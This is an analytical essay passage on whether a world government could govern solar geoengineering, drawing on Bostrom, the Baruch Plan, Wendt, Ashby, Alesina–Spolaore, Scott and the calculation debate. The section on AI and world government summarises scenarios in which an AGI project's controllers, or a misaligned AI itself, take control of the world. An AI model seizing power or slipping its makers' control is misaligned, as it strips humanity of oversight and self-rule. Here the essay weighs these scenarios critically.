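Bostrom (2005) wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton would fend off challengers and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government that could not ground a great power's aircraft would not qualify as a singleton. A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, though he stressed that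 it could be good, bad or neutral.

Bostrom later gave a more urgent argument for global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point draw a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world order changes. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity (now about 1.2 billion people) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

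The world order that would have to change is what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that somebody will misuse almost any power that becomes widely available. Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world:

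- Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a small group, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to do something devastating, such as striking first in a nuclear war.
- Millions of people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- An experiment that everyone considers safe turns out to be catastrophic.

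He argues that neither giving up technology nor changing people's motives would protect against all of these. That leaves much stronger policing within states, much stronger governance between them, or both. He also doubts that the world could wait for a clear warning, since governments might need decades to negotiate and the warning might come only weeks before the disaster. During the Cold War, everyone accepted that nuclear war was a danger, and the superpowers still amassed as many as 70,000 warheads.

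Planetary engineering only partly fits this argument. A free driver resembles the state tempted to strike first, because both are powerful actors with an incentive to do something that harms others. But choosing the wrong amount of cooling is unlikely to kill a billion people. Harm on that scale would have to come from a war over the programme, or from a termination shock on top of some other catastrophe. Bostrom advises against developing forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate, but he also notes that global warming might threaten civilisation only if geoengineering turned out to be infeasible.

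His argument also supports less than a full world government. He calls for institutions that can settle the few disputes in which failure would be devastating, and these need not make states cooperate on anything else. For aerosols, they could also do without the mass surveillance of individuals that he discusses at length, because no ordinary individual could cool the planet. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom did not say whether the hypothesis is true or whether its remedy would be worse than the risk.

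### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed giving an international body control of a dangerous technology. In January 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control them. The committee proposed a global authority that would manage every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that could lead to weapons and leave peaceful uses to states, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the proposal with important changes and presented it on 14 June 1946.

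*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license and inspect the others. Only the authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating. Its plants would be in many countries. Inspection would be simpler because any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owners intended. An authority for SRM could use the same rule, making it illegal for any aircraft but its own to release aerosols in the stratosphere.

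Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for violations. A great power could block punishment with its UN veto, so he proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to make bombs. Time reported that delegates received the speech warmly but then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The order of the steps caused just as much trouble. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while its rival still had the bomb. The Soviet counter-proposal, the Gromyko Plan, put a ban on the weapons first. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, says the United States refused because it feared Soviet troops in Europe at a time when American soldiers were going home. The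 Soviet Union would not surrender its veto and abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, and by early 1947 the American plan had failed.

Neither side had much faith in the talks. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. According to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the plan's opponents complained that the authority would be a trust under American domination. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two powers had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, so better wording on the veto would probably not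 have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that radical schemes can win wide support when a technology frightens people, but that some of this support is cynical and much of it is fragile.

An SRM authority would have some advantages over Baruch's. Hiding equipment from it would matter less, because ten hidden aircraft would have almost no effect on the climate, while ten hidden bombs would be a decisive weapon. No state has an aerosol fleet yet, and if governments acted before one was built, they could avoid the argument over who disarms first. But Baruch's audience had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and SRM has produced no comparable shock. Grounding a great power's aircraft would also require a force that the power could not defeat or veto, just as seizing its uranium would. In this respect, an authority over a single technology is nearly as hard to create as a world government.

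### Is a world state inevitable?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically nobody in the current scholarly debates supports a coercive, centralised world government modelled on the state. Wendt (2003) is an outlier who argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that a single world state will form anyway. He guessed that this would happen within 100 years, but said his argument did not depend on the date.

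Wendt argues that advances in weapons and what he calls the struggle for recognition would together lead to a world state. States that cannot trust each other keep improving their weapons, which makes wars more destructive and security on a larger scale more attractive. This would not be enough on its own, because nuclear deterrence may let states live side by side indefinitely. But people and nations also want others to accept them as equals with rights, and those who are denied this will fight for it. As weapons improve, even weaker groups can do serious harm to those who refuse them. The world would therefore move from a system of states to a society of states, then to a world society, collective security and finally a world state. Wendt thinks no earlier stage could be permanent, because great powers could still use violence without answering to anyone.

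As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. The number halved only about once every 260 years, and at that rate it would take roughly another 2,000 years to get from 200 to one. The recent trend is also upward. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonised peoples sought recognition by founding states. Wendt acknowledges the effect of decolonisation, but it is a bigger problem for his theory than for the count, because in these cases the struggle for recognition split political units.

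Other critics dispute that a world state is inevitable. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), his half of an exchange with Wendt, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon argues that people can choose differently and that history can go backwards, so a world state is possible but not inevitable. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* similarly objects that early choices in politics constrain later ones and can lead institutions away from any supposed destination. The chapter *Emergence of World Statehood* keeps Wendt's account of how a wider community might form but treats the outcome as open. Daniel Deudney, whose work on nuclear weapons Wendt relies on, claims only that integration is probable.

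The critics' argument is stronger. An unstable system has to change, but the change could be a nuclear war that leaves nobody able to govern the planet. Wendt's theory is more useful for explaining what would push states together than for predicting what will happen, and it gives no reason to expect a world government in time to manage the first aerosol programmes.

### Consent and emergency

Governments could instead found a federation deliberately. Wendt's model, a completed European Union on a global scale, suggests that states could pool one power at a time and keep the rest. Such a federation would have more legitimacy than any rival scheme and would give weak countries a say in its rules. But it would be slow to form, because the states with the most to lose can hold out. C does best when it acts alone, so it would join only if the others paid it or if it feared retaliation. The federation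 also couldn't easily start without the great powers and admit them later, because the aircraft it would have to control are theirs.

An emergency could speed the formation of a world government. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. A series of lethal heatwaves and failed harvests might likewise persuade governments to give a council special powers over the climate, or one state might take those powers itself. Bostrom accepts that, for his hypothesis, a dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on the world in a dire emergency. He says this only about preventing devastation and does not claim that it would be just.

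Emergency powers are hard to take back, and planetary engineering would make them harder to take back. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for six months at most, until Sulla and then Caesar ignored the limit. A council that had cooled the planet by one degree could truthfully say that stopping after six months would be dangerous, which would give it a good reason to stay in office for decades, even if it had not planned to. Governments could reduce this danger by separating the programme from the council, so that the staff and aircraft could continue the work after the council members had to leave office.

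### Could an AI project become the government?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill considers how a world government could start with one organisation's AI rather than a treaty or a war. The first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would have to decide whose instructions the AI would follow. The obvious choice is the organisation's own board. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", the board might soon command technology so superior that nobody could resist it. The board could build an army of machines, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing the same technology, and it would share power only if it chose to.

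This would happen only if people could align AI, so that it pursued the goals they intended, and nobody intervened in time. AI progress would also have to be fast, continue for a long time, and take place mostly inside one project. A company is the least likely founder of a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could threaten a single state with war, or cut off parts it needs to make computer chips, until it shared the AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop. MacAskill therefore thinks the outcome depends heavily on who builds AGI. He calls his more detailed picture of what the winner could do speculative.

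Forethought draws some conclusions from this, though it says it holds them weakly. If the project might end up governing the world, there is more reason for governments rather than a company to run it, and for several democratic governments to share control. Members should have fixed, weighted votes, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The first arrangement should expire after a set number of years, as the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

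A footnote illustrates why several governments are safer than one. Suppose each leader has a 20 percent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. This holds only if the four act independently. If one government owned the data centres and the others depended on it for defence, the chance could be close to 20 percent again.

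The case for leaving most countries out is weaker for planetary engineering than for AI in general. MacAskill argues that moral diversity increases most when power moves from one ruler to a coalition representing at least a hundred million people, and that including all eight billion adds much less. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. But the eight likely members he lists are all rich, and only Australia has much land in the tropics. A morally diverse coalition could still have little diversity of climate, and it would leave out most of the people with the strongest interest in how much the world is cooled.

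The note describes itself as work in progress from a line of research that its author does not plan to continue. It also cautions that its recommendations are based only on the possibility of world government, and that other considerations could outweigh them. For instance, government control might concentrate power even more, or governments might handle dangerous AI worse than companies would.

Ira Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, argues that AGI would probably improve itself so rapidly that it could establish a world government of its own. This is a stronger claim than MacAskill's scenario, in which people give the orders and AI makes them irresistible. It requires everything MacAskill assumes about speed and concentration, and also that the AI decide to rule and that its makers fail to prevent it. An AI able to take power would not necessarily want to, so the "will"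 in Straus's title is too strong. MacAskill lists takeover by a misaligned AI as one possibility among several.

### The danger of tyranny

Immanuel Kant wanted perpetual peace but not a world state. In 1795 he argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so a single state over all nations would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. Wendt replies that Kant was partly reasoning from the technology of his day, when an order could take months to cross an ocean. India now has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and it holds elections, so size alone does not make a government despotic. But the technologies that let elected officials govern a continent would work equally well for a dictator.

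The economist Bryan Caplan raises a harder objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than earlier tyrannies because it would have no outside rivals. East Germans could watch West German television, and millions of them left. When the border opened in 1989, the government lasted less than a year. Bostrom agrees that competition between states limits the damage a bad state can do. A failing state may lose its people to its neighbours, copy their inventions or suffer an invasion, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this could happen under a bad world government.

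The loss of rivals could matter a great deal if it made tyrannies last longer. Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. With 200 states of equal population, about 20 become tyrannies, and a tenth of humanity lives under them. With one world state, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone lives under tyranny, so the average number of victims is the same. But if a tyranny lasts 50 years with free neighbours and 500 years without them, the world state causes ten times as much suffering on average. To cause no more suffering than the 200 states, it would need at most a 1 percent chance of becoming a tyranny.

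Federalists reply that a world state could have much better safeguards than the average country today. Luis Cabrera, a political theorist who defends democratic government above the level of the state, is among those who think there are options besides sovereign nations and a global despot. A world federation could have elections, independent courts and a short list of powers, and leave schools, policing and most taxes to its members. Many people already live under tyrannies that national sovereignty protects from outside interference, and a world court might help them. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different kinds of society, which would preserve some of the examples and places of refuge.

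In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous for states to remain fully independent, but that a world state with power concentrated at the top would threaten freedom. He prefers a union whose members restrain one another and whose centre cannot command them all. He takes the early United States as a model because its states kept their own militias. An obvious weakness of this model is that some of those states used their forces to fight for slavery in the Civil War. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he adds that whoever dominated the space around Earth might be able to dominate the planet. That warning would apply to whoever built and controlled a sunshade.

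Safeguards against tyranny would also make free drivers harder to stop. If China, India and the United States kept enough force to resist a despotic world government, they could also resist a legitimate one that told them to ground their aircraft. If they gave up that force, the world government could stop their flights, but they would have only votes and courts to protect them from it. A federation could lessen the problem by keeping each member weaker than all the others combined, so that no country could defy the rest or take over the central government. An intelligence explosion of the kind MacAskill describes could end that balance by making one member strong enough to match the others. AI might also help a tyranny stay in power permanently.

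### Would a planetary sovereign restrain capitalism or protect it?

A world government could regulate companies in ways that no country can alone. A firm that dislikes one country's rules can move to another, but it could not move outside a world government's jurisdiction. The government could tax emissions at the same rate everywhere, override patents on aerosol particles, and forbid contractors to sell cooling to the highest bidder, though it might not want to.

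The geographers Geoff Mann and Joel Wainwright expect the opposite. Their book *Climate Leviathan* (2018) is named after *Leviathan*, in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. They sort possible futures by whether a planetary sovereign emerges and whether the economy remains capitalist.

| | Capitalist economy | Non-capitalist economy |
|---|---|---|
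| Planetary sovereign | Climate Leviathan | Climate Mao |
| No planetary sovereign | Climate Behemoth | Climate X |

Mann and Wainwright think Climate Leviathan is the most likely outcome. Its rulers would declare an emergency, decide who may emit and who must sacrifice, and claim to be saving life on Earth, while preserving the capitalist system that caused the warming. Climate Mao would use similar powers against capital, and Climate Behemoth is a nationalist backlash against global control. Mann and Wainwright favour Climate X, a movement for climate justice that rejects both capitalism and planetary sovereignty. They describe it much less precisely than the futures they fear.

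SRM would suit a Leviathan because aerosols cost much less than removing carbon dioxide from the air. A government that depended on business for its taxes and popularity would be tempted to pay for the cooling and let emissions continue. Companies would also find it easier to capture one government than two hundred. Wendt sets aside the "logic of capital", but he thinks it also leads towards a world state in the long run, which is compatible with Mann and Wainwright's expectation.

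Still, governments that depend on capitalist economies have often restrained particular capitalists. The British Parliament limited children's working hours in the nineteenth century over the objections of mill owners, and the Montreal Protocol ended a profitable trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. Parliament's decisions depended on who could vote and organise, and a world government's probably would too. If the people most exposed to heat and drought had votes that counted, they could demand emissions cuts as well as cooling. Abolishing capitalism would not remove the need for such checks. The Soviet Union had no private cotton companies, but its planners diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up.

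## Is the planet too complex for one authority?

A world government could have the power to ground every unlicensed aircraft and still manage the climate badly, because there might be more problems, in more places, than one authority could respond to. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this concern precisely in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines, animals and societies.

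### The law of requisite variety

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing disturbances, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, and the outcome is the cell where the two meet. The regulator's goal is to get the same outcome every time. But no outcome appears twice in any column, so a regulator that gives the same response to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes.

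If the table has 64 rows and 16 columns, any one outcome can appear at most 16 times, once in each column, so it can cover at most 16 of the 64 rows. Even with the best choices, the regulator can't reduce the number of distinct outcomes below 64 ÷ 16, or four. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety". On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so 6 bits of disturbance minus 4 bits of response leaves 2 bits that the regulator can't remove.

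For example, three regions that can each be too hot, too cold, too wet or too dry have 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible combinations of conditions. An authority with two dials, each with four settings that correct one region, has 16 possible responses. It can keep two regions steady, but the third still goes through all four of its conditions. With a third dial, the authority would have 64 responses and could in principle keep all three regions steady.

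The law sets only a minimum number of responses, so a regulator that has enough can still fail. A single dial with 64 settings would meet the minimum, but if every setting cooled all three regions together, the authority could never cool one and warm another. Ashby also pointed out that the law is a mathematical fact about tables and doesn't depend on experiment, so no new device can overturn it. AI could give an authority more responses and help it choose among them, but the minimum would still apply.

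Natural buffering reduces the amount of regulation needed. The oceans, for instance, absorb much of the heat of an unusual year before anyone has to react. If each response leads to the same outcome for groups of four disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes in the first example falls to 64 ÷ (4 × 16), or one. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this buffering as a separate term in the formula.

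A regulator is also limited by how much information it can receive about disturbances and how much it can send out as orders. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. That is less than 6 percent of the 10 million he would need. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a 12-hour day, so he couldn't counter every move even with perfect intelligence. Ashby used the same reasoning to argue that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this. The remark applies only to Hitler's own decisions, since his officials made many others without asking him.

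Ashby thought that the difficulty of regulating a system depends on the variety of its disturbances, not on size alone. That variety may be smaller than it looks. Twenty regions that turn warm or cool independently can produce just over a million combinations, but only two if they always change together. Greenhouse warming is closer to the second case, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. An authority could offset much of the warming by choosing one number, the total amount of cooling. Rainfall varies much more from place to place, so an authority that promised only to hold down the average temperature would have a far easier job than one that promised every region its old climate.

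### Does a regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that regulating a system well requires modelling it. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimises their entropy.

Their proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a drought with action X and sometimes with action Y. If the two lead to different outcomes, the regulator isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards the action whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, it can drop one action without changing the result. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as a model because it maps the system's states onto the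 regulator's actions.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). Conant and Ashby accepted that other regulators could do equally well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. The "model" can also be just a list of instructions, such as "above 20 °C, turn off the heater". It need not predict anything, and if one response suits every state, all the instructions can be the same. The theorem's definition of "optimal" requires only that outcomes be predictable, so an authority that reliably froze the planet would count as optimal.

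Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem that uses a different idea of a model. They call a regulator good if it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits forever from at least one set of starting conditions. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as information comes in. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on how the observer chooses to interpret the regulator. Neither theorem shows that a planetary authority would need a detailed simulation of the Earth, or that such a simulation would be enough.

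Conant and Ashby's remarks about timing are more useful in practice. A regulator that reacts only to errors has to let some error happen first. A cow, by contrast, has nerves in its skin that detect cold air, so its body can produce more heat before its blood cools. Likewise, an authority that watched only the global temperature would respond late to a large volcanic eruption. If it also watched volcanoes, it could cut back its own aerosols before the planet became too cold. To know how far to cut, it would need a model in the ordinary sense, one that predicts the eruption's effects.

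### Bar-Yam's limit on hierarchies

No president could keep track of every region's weather, so a world government would delegate. But in *Complexity Rising*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam argues that delegation has limits too. He considers an idealised hierarchy in which people can coordinate only through a boss they share. If two workers in different departments want to work together, their request goes up until it reaches someone in charge of both, and the orders come back down. Managers at each level summarise what they pass up and add detail to what they pass down, so the people at the top don't have to know what every worker is doing.

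This works well for a Roman legion, in which thousands of people do much the same thing. But any decision that involves the whole organisation has to go through the person or committee at the top. If coordinating the organisation requires decisions more complex than they can handle, the hierarchy fails, and its parts have to coordinate directly with each other. *Complexity Rising* uses a city's food supply as an example. Thousands of shops and restaurants want different goods at different times, and a central controller could cope only by allowing a few products in a few stores, much as communist governments did. (The economist Friedrich Hayek had earlier made a related argument against economic planning.)

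Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, add that choosing the right responses can be much harder than having enough of them. Ten situations and ten responses can be paired off in 3,628,800 ways. They also argue that central organisations are better at some tasks than others. A large agency can run a vaccination campaign because nearly everyone gets the same treatment, but individual patients' care needs many local decisions. The eurozone may suffer from a similar mismatch, since it has one monetary policy for countries that largely make their own budgets. Like a single interest rate, a single amount of planetary cooling would suit some countries better than others.

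Nobody has measured how much complexity one authority can manage, which weakens the argument. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam admit that they haven't calculated the complexity of any of their examples, but think rough comparisons are enough where the mismatch is large. That is fair for the Soviet economy, but we can't establish from it whether a cooling programme would also be too complex. Bar-Yam cited the fall of dictatorships and the restructuring of corporations as signs that hierarchies were giving way to networks, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs 1.4 billion people, partly by leaving many decisions to provinces and markets.

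### What the centre can leave to others

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon explained why a central authority may not need to know much. Many complex systems are what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that connections are strong within their parts and weak between them. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out within a room long before they do across the building. Someone managing heat flow between rooms can therefore ignore the cubicles and track only each room's average temperature.

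Near-decomposability can greatly reduce a central planner's work. Suppose a planet has 100 regions, each with 20 variables that matter, such as rainfall and soil moisture. If any of the 2,000 variables could affect any other, the planner would have 1,999,000 pairs to consider. If regions affect each other only through their averages, the planner has 4,950 pairs of regions to consider, about a quarter of one percent of the original number, and each regional office has 190 pairs of its own. Bar-Yam's limit would then rule out a world government that tried to run everything, but not one that controlled a few global variables and left the rest alone.

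Only some climate problems can be handled locally. A town can build drains or plant trees without the rest of the world's agreement. But during an El Niño, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, rainfall changes in places as far apart as Peru, Indonesia and East Africa. A planetary authority couldn't manage each region separately, because shading one might cause a drought in another.

The authority's departments would also have to coordinate wherever the parts of the climate they manage are connected. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe two pairs of friends who need to move two 200-pound sofas. Each person can lift 100 pounds but can coordinate only with her own friend. If one member of each pair goes to each sofa, neither sofa moves, although the group is strong enough to lift both. A world government with one ministry for sunlight and another for water could fail in the same way, because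 reducing sunlight changes rainfall.

Even a well-organised central authority would make some mistakes that affected everyone. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine 100 ladders that each have a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, the chance that they all fall is one in 10 to the power of 100. If they are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but they may all fall at once. Similarly, a single authority could stop rival cooling programmes from interfering with each other, but if it chose the wrong dose, the mistake would affect every region.

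### How large should a state be?

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked more generally when the savings from a larger state outweigh the difficulty of governing people who want different things. Their model spreads the world's population evenly along a line. In their later book, *The Size of Nations*, a person's position on the line represents both where they live and which policies they prefer.

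Each state covers a stretch of the line of length s, with its government in the middle. A government costs k to run however many people it serves, so each citizen pays k/s. Citizens also lose a for every unit of distance between them and the government. They live between 0 and s/2 from the middle, so their average distance is s/4, and the average cost per person is

k/s + as/4

A larger state spreads the fixed cost over more taxpayers but puts more of them far from the government. At the best size, the saving from a little more territory equals the added cost of distance, so k/s² = a/4 and s = 2√(k/a). The cost per person is k + a/4 with one world state and 2k + a/8 with two equal states, so one state is better than two when k is greater than a/8.

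If a is 16, the threshold is 2:

| Fixed cost k | One state | Two states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 17 |

A union can have a lower average cost than two separate states even if most people would vote to leave it. If k is 3, the average cost is 7 in one state and 8 in two. But for people at either end of the line, the cost is 11 in one state and 10 in two, and about 56 percent of the population would be better off after a split. People near the middle would be worse off because they would then live at the edge of a state. This is why Alesina and Spolaore found that democratisation leads to secessions, and that without suitable redistribution the world ends up with too many countries. Under the world state, people near the middle could pay the others to stay.

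A critical review from the Independent Institute shows how much depends on the assumption that losses rise in proportion to distance. If they rise faster, a small minority far from the government may suffer greatly but lack the votes to leave, so democracy could produce countries that are too large.

The basic model also ignores effects that cross borders. Suppose dividing the world in two adds a cost of e per person, because each state pollutes the other and neither takes this into account. One state is then better when k + e is greater than a/8. If a is 16 and k is 1, e would have to be more than 1. If a treaty could prevent half of the damage, e would have to be more than 2. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) lists the ability to deal with such effects among the advantages of larger states.

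Aerosols require a bigger change to the model. When a state splits, each half can have its own school system, but both still live under the same layer of particles. Let position on the line be the cooling each person wants, from 0 to 1 °C, and again let k be 1 and a be 16. One state would choose 0.5 °C, at an average cost of 1 + 4, or 5. With two states, one would want 0.25 °C and the other 0.75 °C, and the second could act as a free driver and impose its choice on everyone. The average gap between what people wanted and what they got would rise from 0.25 to 0.3125 °C, and the average cost would rise to 1 + 5, or 6. For schools, the same figures give a cost of 5 with one state and 4 with two. These people would therefore do best with two school systems and one aerosol programme.

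The model leaves out tyrants, and nobody has estimated k or a for a world government. It also treats people's preferences as fixed, although Spolaore notes that they change over time. Religion once helped decide the borders of the Low Countries, but language now divides people there more. Trade also weakens the case for large states, because small countries can prosper if they can sell to the whole world.

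The original model also omitted war, which Alesina and Spolaore (1996) added to a later version in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*. They conclude that countries should tend to break up when war becomes less likely, since defence is one of the main things that large states provide more cheaply. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so people would lack one of the oldest reasons to accept rule from a distant capital.

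### What official categories leave out

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, governments know what their citizens want. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that distant officials often don't, because they rely on simplified categories that make a society easier to count, tax and control. When officials reshape the society to fit these categories, they can destroy the practical knowledge that made it work.

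One of Scott's cases is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The foresters measured a forest by the timber it could supply, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce of the same age and cleared the undergrowth. Villagers had known where to find firewood, animal fodder and medicinal plants, but the official accounts recorded none of this, and the knowledge was of little use in a spruce plantation. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil. The damage became obvious only with the second generation, about a century after the experiment began, and Scott cites timber production losses of 20 to 30 percent.

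A planetary authority could make a similar mistake by relying on global mean temperature. A programme might hit its temperature target for decades while shifting the start of the rains that farmers in one district relied on. If the authority recorded only annual averages, it might not notice the shift. Reports from the farmers would help only if someone there had the time and motive to read them.

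In *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil replied that Scott focused too much on states and too little on capitalist markets, which also reduce complicated things to simple measures. The forests illustrate his point, since the foresters wanted timber for its revenue. Similarly, a company paid by the tonne of aerosol would have no more reason than a ministry to check whether the monsoon was late.

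Simplification can also do a lot of good when a problem is much the same everywhere. The same smallpox vaccine worked in every country, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign. But the global campaign also depended on local knowledge, with local health workers finding out from villagers who was ill and then vaccinating the people around each case.

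### Which planetary tasks suit a single authority?

The case for a single authority is strongest when a decision affects everyone, involves only a few variables, and can't differ from one country to the next. Few tasks in planetary engineering meet all three conditions.

| Task | Best level by these tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount of aerosol cooling | One authority | Everyone lives under the same layer |
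| Speed of any phase-out | One authority | A sudden stop would warm every region |
| Measuring the results | Several independent bodies with common standards | One body could make or hide the same error everywhere |
| Removing carbon dioxide | Many operators with common accounts | A tonne removed anywhere has the same effect on the atmosphere |
| Brightening clouds over a reef | Regional, with global rules for large programmes | Small programmes have mostly local effects |
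| Flood defences, crops and protection from heat | Local | Needs vary, and local people know them best |

Even for aerosols, the authority could set the total amount and let several fleets of aircraft spray it. For emissions cuts, the world could likewise agree on a single limit or carbon price, while each country decided how to heat its homes and run its trains. Local tasks don't always need a government. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that fishers and farmers can often write and enforce their own rules for sharing fish and water.

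Rainfall is the hardest case because it suits neither a global nor a local authority. No region could protect its own rain from a global aerosol programme, so regions would have to decide jointly. But a central authority with only two or three controls couldn't give each of a hundred regions the rain it wanted. It would have to choose which regions to protect and compensate the others, and it would need their help to measure their losses.

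## Could a world planner with computers replace markets?

A world government that controlled only a few global variables, such as the amount of cooling, could leave farms and factories to the market. Some socialists want to go further and plan production, because they think competition stops companies from doing what the planet needs. An oil company that left its reserves in the ground would lose investors to one that didn't. If a company built a sunshade, eight billion people would benefit without having to pay for it. *Economic Planning in the Age of Climate Crisis*, by Paul Cockshott and his co-authors, argues for planning. Renato Flores, who admires Cockshott's earlier work, finished the book with more questions than satisfying answers. The Venus Project, a movement founded by the designer Jacque Fresco, would also abolish money and have computers allocate the world's resources.

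Economists have argued about such proposals for over a century in the socialist calculation debate. A planner would have to obtain the right data, do an enormous calculation, and persuade people to carry out the resulting plan. Faster computers help most with the calculation.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not use steel, land and machinery sensibly if nobody could own and trade them. He assumed that the planners were benevolent and knew which final goods people wanted, but still had to choose how to make them. Suppose they want a railway across a mountain range. A tunnel needs 10,000 tonnes more steel than a detour but saves a million litres of diesel a year. If steel costs 800 dollars a tonne and diesel costs 1 dollar a litre, the tunnel pays for itself in eight years. Without prices, the planners have no way to compare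 tonnes of steel with litres of diesel. Mises accepted that a lone farmer could weigh pasture against hunting in his head, but he thought nobody could do this for the long chains of production in a modern economy.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything left over, and repeat until supply matched demand. Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that an efficient plan and a perfectly competitive market satisfy the same equations, so the board would be looking for the prices that such a market would reach.

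By 1967 Lange thought that even the trial and error was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, quote his description of markets as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Lange still saw a use for markets, because some economies might be too complex for any computer, and forecasts of demand had to be checked against what people bought. But he thought markets were poor guides to long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. A sunshade that took 40 years to build would be an extreme case.

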